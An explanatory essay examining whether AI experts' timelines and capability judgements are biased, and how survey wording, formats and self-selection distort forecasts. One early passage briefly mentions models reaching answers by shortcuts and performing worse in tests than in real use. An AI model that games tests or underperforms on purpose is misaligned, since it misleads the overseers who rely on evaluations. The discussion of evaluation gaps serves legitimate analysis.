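# Are AI experts' forecasts biased? Attachment to the human mind, avoidance of regulation and fear of overclaiming

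## The three suspected biases and what would count as bias

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach stated levels of ability and what will follow. Much of it relies on the opinions of AI experts, which here means people who do technical AI research or have published it. Economists, policy staff and company leaders also make forecasts, often with different information and interests.

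Some observers suspect that AI experts underrate existing systems and place human-level AI too far in the future because they consider the human mind special, want to avoid regulation, or fear being caught in another round of hype. Others suspect that experts overestimate AI. Either error would matter because governments plan around what experts tell them.

### What experts judge and who relies on them

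A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In an early example, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years a computer could imitate a person in written conversation well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling which was which after five minutes.

Researchers now collect timelines through surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gathered answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. For the full automation of labour, the 2023 median was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the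 research organisation RAND, points out that full automation, unlike HLMI, requires employers to deploy the machines. It adds that the framing of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Newer surveys cover more topics. The first three rounds of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) dealt with general progress, AI in scientific discovery, and the adoption and social impact of AI, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each.

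A capability judgement concerns what an existing AI system can do, and it depends on the standard for success. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on evidence from before December 2025 and judged that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. In December 2025 the evaluator METR estimated that one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks of nearly five hours, but with success only half the time, which is a much lower bar than reliability. An expert who said "half an hour" that winter was therefore not necessarily underestimating AI.

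Governments rely on such judgements because nothing firmer is available. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of machine learning researchers, asks experts what they believe partly because some aspects of AI progress are hard to quantify. World leaders who met at Bletchley Park in 2023 called for a shared scientific assessment of AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues write for policymakers who face what they call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

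A timeline that is wrong by fifteen years can do damage. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s, yearly assessments of its abilities will come too slowly to inform decisions. An emergency programme begun now might waste a great deal of money if the transformation takes until 2060. The public also sees these dates in the news, and some people will consider them when deciding whether a degree or a trade is worth pursuing.

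Outsiders have few ways to check what the experts tell them. Few timeline forecasts can be scored yet, because most of the predicted dates have not arrived. Capability judgements are hard to check because AI companies keep much of their training data and many internal test results private, and have more capable systems than those they release. An outside group that wanted to build a leading model from scratch to study it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Public tests are of limited help, because models can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and they sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and behaviour in real use the "evaluation gap". Trusting one well-informed expert does not solve the problem either, because people with similar training who work in the same organisations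 and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, as Sarma and colleagues observe.

### The three suspicions

Attachment to the human mind is the suspected bias of wanting to keep believing that human thought is special. Turing described it in 1950 as the "Heads in the Sand" objection. Suppose a language-model researcher who also writes novels is answering a survey question about when AI will write a novel as good as the best human ones. The prospect upsets her, so she remembers the lifeless machine-written pages she has read, forgets the passages that fooled her, and answers 2050. A colleague who knows just as much but has never wanted to be a novelist answers 2035.

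Regulation avoidance means playing down AI so that governments don't regulate it. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, raised the possibility in 2018, and Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argued for it more strongly. For example, legislators might be considering a licence for any system that comes close to human ability, which a researcher's start-up would have to apply for. The researcher might tell them that such systems are at least thirty years away, even though he has told his investors ten.

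Experts who fear overclaiming are suspected of playing down AI to avoid being blamed for hype. The field has been through several "winters", when funding and interest fell after grand promises failed, and both Baum and Yampolskiy mention the worry that careless claims could bring on another. Suppose a professor told a newspaper in her youth that robots would be doing the housework within a decade, and her colleagues still tease her about it. She now expects a competent household robot by 2035 but tells a journalist 2045. If the robot comes early, hardly anyone will hold the cautious date against her, but people would remember a second missed promise for years.

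Turing was answering people who doubted that machines could think at all, while Baum and Yampolskiy were discussing doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and about its dangers. None of them was writing about timelines as such. A researcher can expect human-level AI soon and still think it harmless, so a motive for denying danger is not necessarily a motive for forecasting a late date. The evidence for the motives was also thin. Yampolskiy mostly inferred them from the careers, grants and stock options that researchers had at stake. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), a later survey of the same debate, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy conceded that they could not in good faith judge whether a given sceptic had an ulterior motive.

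All three suspected biases would make experts' timelines too late and their capability judgements too low. Critics also allege bias in the opposite direction. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists are more likely to enter the field, and AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of all-powerful machines attracts investment.

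### Bias and scattered error

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. To measure it in timelines, subtract the year in which something happened from the year the expert forecast, so that a forecast that is too late gives a positive error: error = forecast year − actual year. The bias is the average of the errors over many forecasts. The scatter is the spread of the errors around that average, and the two combine in a simple way:

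mean squared error = bias² + variance

An expert whose three forecasts are 2, 8 and 14 years too late has a bias of 8 years. An expert whose forecasts are 9 years too early, exactly right and 9 years too late has a bias of zero. Both are unreliable, but only the first expert's bias gives any reason to suspect a motive.

A 2016 AI Impacts survey provides a real example of scatter. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, later compared the surveyed researchers' predicted dates with events and counted six milestones placed too early and six too late. Unbiased forecasting would look like this, but the count ignores the size of each miss. Six forecasts that were a year too early and six that were ten years too late would produce the same count and an average bias of four and a half years toward late dates.

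The distinction matters for surveys because averaging reduces scatter but not bias. If individual errors are independent and typically run to 30 years, the chance error in the average of 2,778 answers is about 30/√2,778, or a little over half a year. If everyone also leans ten years late, the average will be about ten years late however many people respond. The "wisdom of crowds" depends on errors that differ from person to person. A shared motive would break that condition, but so would a shared honest mistake, for instance if most of the field extended a trend that later sped up, so evidence of bias isn't enough to prove a motive.

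### Three routes to a low forecast

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. According to Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, people search memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion they want, and draw it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. For example, people who want to believe that they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures. The search usually feels fair to them because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind. They do accept unwelcome conclusions when they cannot build a respectable case against them. AI timelines leave more room for motivated reasoning than most subjects because so few of the predicted dates have passed.

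The wish may concern a person's idea of who they are, or something narrower such as money or comfort. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, doubt that the two can be sharply separated. A coffee drinker may resist the claim that coffee is unhealthy because he wants to keep enjoying it, or because he sees himself as a coffee drinker. Similarly, a researcher who dismisses human-level AI while a licensing bill is pending could be protecting her income or her sense of herself as someone who builds useful things. Hutmacher and colleagues also say that how to tell motivated reasoning from other sources of bias is an open question. Kunda recounts that critics raised this difficulty in the 1970s, arguing that a self-serving conclusion may simply look more plausible to someone given what they already believed.

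A public-private gap is the difference between what an expert says openly and what the expert believes. The expert may reason soundly and still misreport the conclusion. The professor who expects household robots by 2035 but tells the journalist 2045 has a gap of ten years. The start-up founder's gap is harder to measure because he has given one date to legislators and another to investors, and an outsider cannot tell which date, if either, he believes.

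A selection effect is a distortion caused by who enters a field or answers a survey, not by how anyone reasons. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of earlier AI Impacts surveys said too few people had replied to represent the field. If the researchers who expect the most from AI work at companies that discourage them from answering, a survey will understate the field's expectations even if every reply is careful and honest.

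These routes are hard to tell apart from outside, as an invented example shows. Suppose five experts publish estimates of the chance that AI will do a certain job as well as people by 2035, and their answers are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent, an average of 40. Suppose also that the whole field would average 60 per cent if everyone in it weighed the evidence fairly and spoke openly, although nobody could know this in real life.

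With motivated reasoning, the five would have reached 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent if they had weighed the evidence fairly, but each talked themselves down by 20 points and sincerely believes the published number. With a public-private gap, the five weighed the evidence fairly and believe 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, but each took off 20 points before publishing. With a selection effect, the five reached their published numbers fairly and believe them, but four colleagues who would have said 80, 85, 85 and 90 per cent never answered. The average across all nine would have been 60 per cent.

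| Route to the published 40% | What the five believe (average) | What the five would believe on a fair weighing | What the whole field would believe on a fair weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Public-private gap | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Selection effect | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The 20 points are lost at a different step in each row, so a remedy for one row may do nothing for another. A survey that the experts trusted to be anonymous would raise the average to 60 if they had been shading their public answers, but would leave it at 40 if they had persuaded themselves or if the four colleagues still stayed away. Real experts may also combine these routes. For example, someone who gives cautious dates in public for ten years may well come to believe them.

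The same five numbers are equally compatible with no bias. If the whole field had weighed the evidence fairly and also averaged 40 per cent, the published forecasts would look the same. The machine's arrival in 2035 wouldn't settle the question either, because an event with a 40 per cent chance happens two times in five.

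## What each suspicion predicts, and what a motive cannot prove

An outsider could learn that all five experts in that example dreaded regulation and still not know whether their estimate of 40 per cent was too low. Hopes do not affect when a machine arrives, and people sometimes want a conclusion that happens to be true.

### A motive does not make a claim false

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from. C. S. Lewis described a common form of it in 1941, in a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints. He imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Anyone who wants to know whether this is wishful thinking has to check his arithmetic, because examining his state of mind can't settle it. If the arithmetic is wrong, they can then ask whether he made the mistake because he hoped for a large balance.

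Lewis named the habit of explaining away a belief without checking whether it is true "Bulverism", after the fictional Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and the boy concludes that he need never refute anyone again. Lewis also distinguishes ordinary causes of belief from the special kind of cause that we call a reason, in a passage from the same essay quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). The Bulverist assumes that his own side has reasons for its beliefs, while treating the other side's beliefs as the product of ordinary causes.

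Someone who says "she only gives 2050 because she writes novels" or "he only gives 2030 because he owns shares" has not done the calculation needed to support the claim.

### Why an outsider may still ask about motives

An outsider who cannot check an AI timeline has to decide whom to trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

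Most of these kinds of evidence are weaker than they look. A layperson can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, but a skilled debater can create that impression without knowing more. Agreement helps only if the experts who agree are at least partly independent. If a professor's twenty students would repeat her forecast whether it was true or false, their forecasts add no evidence to hers. Credentials depend on the approval of established experts, so they don't protect against a mistake those experts share. Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide, though a layperson can seldom find them.

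Goldman says that a layperson with nothing else to go on may trust one expert less than another if there is excellent evidence that the first is biased and none that the second is. He cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies that nonprofit organisations paid for, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those that drug companies paid for. The difference is large enough to make a reader wary of company studies, but we can't tell how much of it is due to bias, because companies may have mainly sponsored trials of drugs that already looked promising.

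Asking more experts does not correct a bias that the whole field shares. Attachment to the human mind could be such a bias, since every AI expert is human. Goldman also describes a shared bias that would work in the opposite direction: researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a motive should matter:

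odds after hearing the expert = odds before × (chance the expert would say this if it were true ÷ chance the expert would say it if it were false)

Suppose an outsider thinks human-level AI is equally likely to come before or after 2040. If a candid expert who is right four times in five says "after", the outsider should believe it with 80 per cent confidence. A second expert has a motive for late dates, and would say "after" 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 70 per cent of the time if it were false. Hearing "after" from this expert should raise the outsider's confidence only to about 58 per cent. If a third expert would say "after" whether or not it were true, the outsider's confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

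The motive weakens the testimony and can make it worthless, but it never turns "after" into evidence for "before". If the second expert says "before", the outsider should believe it with about 86 per cent confidence. That is more confidence than if the candid expert had said it, because a statement against the speaker's interest is unusually good evidence.

### Each side can debunk the other

These calculations assume that the outsider knows who has a motive and how strongly it affects them. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) doubts that people are good at finding this out. He uses "debunking" to mean concluding that we should put less trust in what someone says about a question because they are biased about it. That inference is reasonable, but it is hard to justify the belief that someone is biased, and he examines four ways of trying to do so.

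Bulver's way of arguing that an opponent is biased starts from one's own view. I am right, and my opponent is informed and intelligent but disagrees, so my opponent must be biased. Ballantyne rejects this because anyone could use it to dismiss anyone who disagrees. Another way is to show that the opponent has ignored evidence that compels agreement, as members of the Flat Earth Society do. That might work against an expert who denies that a system can do something it has plainly done, but no current evidence compels agreement on a particular date for human-level AI.

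A more promising way to show bias is to point to something known to distort judgement. Suppose a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played best, and he turns out to be Aksel's father. Even then, there may be what Ballantyne calls an "enlightening" factor, which counteracts the bias. The father might judge such contests professionally and have training in resisting favouritism. Similarly, a researcher who owns shares in an AI company may have published forecasts for years, had them scored for accuracy, and be anxious to protect that record. People who have found a motive rarely look for such a factor. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so expertise alone may not be enough of a safeguard.

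The last way is to claim that one is unbiased, so the fault must be the opponent's. Psychologists have found that people see bias in others far more readily than in themselves. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. In one study that Ballantyne reports, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed more self-interest to the US president than supporters did. Ballantyne compares a confident debunker to a pilot above 10,000 feet who may be short of oxygen. Her fuel calculations will seem sound to her either way, so she needs an instrument to check whether she can trust them.

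In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that, according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*, accused many people of "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". (Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the industry they are meant to restrain.) Sacks also blamed the company for state regulation that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. If both charges were true, an outsider would have reason to discount what both men said, but would still know no more about how dangerous AI is.

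Ballantyne argues that people should hold controversial views less firmly, because they cannot explain away dissent as often as they would like. They also need principled methods for judging bias, which they apply to themselves as well as to others. One such method is to state in advance what each charge of bias predicts, including charges against one's own side, and what result would count against it.

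### What the three suspicions predict

If attachment to the human mind biases experts, we would expect them to underrate AI more at creative and insightful work than at routine work of the same difficulty, because few people feel diminished by a machine that sorts invoices.

An invented example shows what a researcher would have to measure to test for attachment. Editors who don't know which stories a machine wrote accept 40 per cent of an AI system's stories, and accountants accept 40 per cent of its tax returns. AI experts who write fiction guess 25 per cent for the stories and 38 per cent for the tax returns. Their colleagues who don't write fiction guess 33 and 38 per cent. The writers' guess is therefore 13 points lower for stories than for tax returns, and their colleagues' guess is 5 points lower. The 5 points may have an honest explanation, such as firmer published evidence about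 tax work. Attachment would explain the writers' extra 8 points. Better knowledge of fiction can't easily explain them, because the writers' guess about the stories is less accurate than their colleagues'.

Anonymity should do little to raise such sincere judgements, but a boost to self-esteem might. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Baum suggests that people whose sense of self-worth is secure become more receptive to information that would otherwise threaten it. An experimenter could ask half the experts to write about something they are proud of before all of them judge a machine's poems. If attachment to the human mind lowers the experts' marks, that half should give higher ones.

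If experts bias their forecasts to avoid regulation, the bias should be larger in judgements of risk, which worry lawmakers, than in forecasts of test scores. An expert who wants to stop a licensing bill gains more by playing down the chance of a catastrophe than by playing down next year's score on a standard coding test. The bias should also grow while a bill is pending, and be greatest among people whose income the bill threatens. A sound test would follow the same experts before, during and after the bill, and compare them with experts whose work the bill would not affect. Without following the same people, a change in who speaks up could look like a change of mind, because people who sincerely think AI is harmless have more reason to speak when a law is being considered.

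If experts knowingly slant their public answers, the bias should disappear in private, but it should remain if they have persuaded themselves that those answers are right. The second case fits a remark by the novelist Upton Sinclair, quoted by Yampolskiy, that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

Fear of overclaiming should be strongest among people who worked in AI when its funding collapsed, and weaker in anonymous answers, because nobody can be blamed for them. It should affect bold, dated forecasts more than obscure technical ones, because journalists don't write about missed forecasts on obscure benchmarks. But researchers who lived through a collapse are also older and have seen more forecasts fail, which is a good reason for caution. It would be fairer to compare them with people of the same age who came to AI later from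 another field.

### The suspicions that experts exaggerate

The computer scientist Andrew Ng lists several motives for exaggerating AI's dangers. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch, he asks why well-informed people warn that AI could cause human extinction, a scenario he considers science fiction. He accuses companies that train large models of pressing governments to impose rules that burden their competitors, including those that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He also says that some entrepreneurs talk up the danger of their technology to attract investors, and that raising alarm brings easy publicity and lets people cast themselves as saviours. Others, he says, could profit by selling help with the resulting rules.

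Ng also describes how someone could become an alarmist without planning to. They make a mild remark about the dangers of AI, receive praise and attention, and make a stronger one. After a few rounds of this, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. If this happens, a person's warnings would get stronger as their audience grew, and the person would then resist contrary evidence. The same process would apply to a commentator who became known for calling AI a bubble, although Ng mentions only alarmists. He relies on his own observations rather than data, and concedes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess. He prefers to argue about policies on their merits, and he declares his own interest in open source.

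If forecasts are commercial hype, people with shares to sell should make inflated claims about AI's speed and ability around the time they sell them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, applies the idea to warnings as well. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering enormous share offerings, and a warning that AI could end civilisation also implies that it is capable enough for office work. Serazio allows that the people who give the warnings may be sincere and the risks real, so evidence of sincerity does not refute this charge. Refuting it would take evidence that company staff warn no more than people who have nothing to sell.

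Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that such evidence exists. He points to surveys in which academics with no company ties share the worry, and to company leaders who voiced it before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was discussing the risk in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. By the arithmetic above, a warning that could cost the speaker money deserves extra weight. Amodei's early worry shows that Anthropic's interests did not create his belief, though they could still affect how often and how loudly he expresses it. This evidence concerns only warnings of danger, so a company could still be too optimistic about its release dates.

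The table lists the six suspicions. Each result in the last column would count against a suspicion only if the groups being compared were otherwise alike.

| Suspicion | Who should show it most | On which questions | In public or in private | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the human mind | Experts who prize a human skill, above all one they practise | Creativity and insight, more than equally hard routine work | Both | As AI approaches the prized skill | Experts who prize the skill underrate AI at it no more than their colleagues do |
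| Regulation avoidance | People whose income a law would threaten | Risk, more than benchmark scores | Mainly in public, or both if they have persuaded themselves | While a bill is pending | Their risk estimates stay the same when a bill appears |
| Fear of overclaiming | People who worked in AI during a funding collapse | Bold forecasts with dates | Mainly in public | After a well-known promise fails | Signed answers are no more cautious than anonymous ones, and veterans no more cautious than newcomers of the same age |
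| Commercial hype | Company leaders and staff with shares | Speed of progress and the power of their own systems | Mainly in public | Before fundraising or a share offering | People with no stake make equally strong claims |
| Rules that burden rivals | Companies already in the lead | Dangers that rivals' systems pose | Mainly in public, to lawmakers | While lawmakers draft rules | The companies back rules that cost them more than their rivals |
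| Attention and consistency | Commentators with a large following | The claim that made them known | In public first, later perhaps in private | After praise, and again when evidence turns against them | They change their minds as readily as experts without a following |

### Motives that cannot be told apart

Several rows of the table overlap. If a veteran researcher at a company gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under her own name and 25 per cent anonymously, regulation avoidance and fear of overclaiming explain the gap equally well, because anonymity removes both the threat of regulation and the threat of ridicule. Separating the two motives would require a case in which only one operates. Fear of overclaiming should also make her cautious about predicting when a harmless household robot will arrive, which no pending law covers. Regulation avoidance should make her more cautious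 before a legislative committee than before a journalist.

Commercial hype and the wish to burden rivals are just as hard to separate when a share offering and a new law are both expected. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, and Serazio wrote within four days of each other about the same wave of warnings. Ahmadzai accused companies of stirring up panic to get rules that protect the powerful, while Serazio saw a sales pitch. The warnings fit both accounts. The difference would show in how a company responds to the details of a law, because a company that only wanted to impress investors would have no reason to care whether the rules fell more heavily on its rivals.

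Some motives could bias forecasts in either direction, so they can't be tested until someone specifies which direction to expect. Yampolskiy compares AI developers to tobacco companies and expects their financial interests to make them deny danger, while Ng expects financial interests to make them exaggerate it. The critics also disagree about the effects of alarm. Ng thinks it leads to heavy regulation. A Nature editorial, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, argues that talk of all-powerful machines sets nations racing to develop AI and so weakens the case for regulating the industry. Yann LeCun shared computing's Turing Award in 2018 with two researchers who now warn of catastrophe. He runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. A critic could attribute his lack of worry to the company, but could have explained alarm the same way.

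Opposite motives can also cancel out. If a company's staff overstate their forecasts by 15 points when they think of investors and understate them by 15 points when they think of lawmakers, their average answer can be accurate even though both motives are strong. A survey that reported only the average would then find no bias. A researcher could detect the two motives by telling half the staff, chosen at random, that investors will read their answers and the other half that lawmakers will.

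## Gathering forecasts that can be compared

That experiment would work because both halves of the staff would answer the same question in the same week. Published forecasts usually differ in wording, respondents and date, and any of these differences can produce a gap that looks like bias. AI changes so fast that surveys from before 2025 are not evidence of current opinion, though they do show what researchers believed at the time and how a survey can mislead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), which began in June 2025, provides newer timelines.

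### Two dates from the same survey

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and the 2023 survey had nearly four times as many. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers to two questions about when machines will be able to do everything people do.

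The HLMI question covered "every task", and the question about the full automation of labour covered "all occupations". In both, the standard was that "unaided machines" could do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excluded jobs such as jury service, where simply being human is an advantage.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. But the forecasts for the two milestones were decades apart in all three surveys. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 per cent chance of each milestone.

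| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In *Do AI Experts Exist?*, the investor and blogger Peter (2017) suspected that researchers in the 2016 survey were saying what they thought people wanted to hear. They might want funders to believe that AI can solve its problems within a researcher's career, and voters to believe that machines won't take their jobs until after they retire. But Peter recognized that most of the researchers would then have to be lying, or have so little idea when HLMI will arrive that they don't notice how far their answers shift. The size of the gap is also hard to explain this way, because forty or fifty years would be enough to reassure today's workers, and the answer in 2023 was 93 years.

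The other reading is that respondents were answering different questions. Before giving a date for full automation, they gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such an occupation may well give a later date than someone who has been thinking about tasks in general. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by noting that full automation requires employers to deploy the machines, but respondents were told to consider only feasibility, though some may have overlooked that instruction. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

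They also found that the wording of the question had a large effect, which has no obvious connection with funders or voters. Half the respondents were given a list of years and asked for the probability of HLMI by each one, while the other half were given probabilities and asked for the years. The two formats should produce the same forecast, because someone who sees a 50 per cent chance by 2045 should answer "50 per cent" when asked about 2045. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reported that the formats produced different forecasts, and they did so again in 2023. Respondents who named years put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

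Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate of progress gave a third estimate, a median of 19 more years. This is much closer to the 24 years they gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for full automation, so the HLMI date seems to fit better with what they had seen in their own work. Someone scoring the researchers for bias would still have to choose between the two dates. If machines became able to do every task and every job in 2035, the HLMI forecast would be 12 years too late and the full-automation forecast 81 years too late.

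Comparing answers to the same question in different years is safer. The expected date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so opinion probably did shift. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year closer on average.

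### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, found a far larger effect when it surveyed 912 college graduates about existential risks. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median 5 per cent chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100, and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample some examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5 per cent, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

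The follow-up changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the format and how much from the examples. The format alone could plausibly matter. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5 per cent". Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" might therefore answer 1 per cent when using percentages but give a much smaller probability when using odds. A reader commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that we mostly see odds used for rare events, such as lottery wins, and percentages for likelier ones, such as election results. The examples may also have lowered the forecasts, by reminding people how unlikely some events are. A better experiment would show some people the same examples as percentages, and have others answer in odds with only everyday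 examples.

Grace and colleagues concede that their own respondents might be open to the same effect, though training in mathematics and knowledge of AI may protect them. They also point out that the researchers who had thought most about AI risk gave higher chances of an extremely bad outcome. Until someone runs the experiment on experts, readers shouldn't compare a low risk estimate given as odds with a high one given as a percentage and conclude that the low one reflects denial.

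### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first round described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's estimate for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the institute's report originally and wrongly described as the chance of that scenario happening.

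The difference is easy to miss, and the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through why it matters. Suppose an expert does believe that rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

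Inferring an expert's own probability from her published answer is no safer. An expert who shared the first expert's opinion of the panel but answered 23 per cent would put the probability of rapid progress at only about 4 per cent. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, which makes 36 per cent the first expert's best answer. If it penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20 per cent, the share she expects in the likelier case.

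Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one panellist, an experienced forecaster, later admitted misreading it. After the criticism, the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now give the 23 per cent as an expected share of panellists. Its researchers defended asking about the panel, saying they can check the answer in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". titotal accepts that reason but recommends also asking experts for their own probability.

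Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask for probabilities, using three scenarios similar to LEAP's. The average economist gave a 61.4 per cent chance of moderate or rapid progress. LEAP's experts had expected 28 per cent of panellists to choose "slow", leaving 72 per cent for the other two. The first figure is a probability and the second an expected share of votes, so the difference of about 11 points does not show that economists are more sceptical than LEAP's experts.

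Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that panellists who expected less had no lower option. One of LEAP's researchers replied that "slow" was also meant to cover anything below it, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. If panellists disagree that much about what AI can do today, two of them can choose the same scenario while expecting very different amounts of progress.

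### Who chooses to answer

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was between 40 and 60 per cent. AI researchers had a median of 5 per cent on a very similar question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, which probably explains much of the difference. But the organisers had also added a qualification to the question and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank to fill in, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

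Self-selection can affect timelines too. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities like a person's. The median respondent gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. All but four were active AI researchers, but AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) notes that people at such a conference were probably much more optimistic than the rest of the field. The test was also ambiguous. When some participants asked about it, the researchers told them to imagine an hour of conversation instead of five minutes, because a chatbot might pass the short version by trickery.

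Three years earlier, organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College had asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than fifty years and 50 said it would never happen. The Dartmouth audience was less committed to AGI, but the milestone was also harder than a Turing test, so we can't tell from the two polls how much the choice of respondents mattered.

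AI Impacts tried to estimate that effect from a collection of public predictions. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher in other areas. AI Impacts attributes most of that gap to error by the AGI researchers, because they are the smaller group. If a field's average forecast is 2060 and the most optimistic tenth, who average 2042, go into AGI, the other nine-tenths will average 2062. The AGI researchers are then 18 years from the field's average, and everyone else is two years from it.

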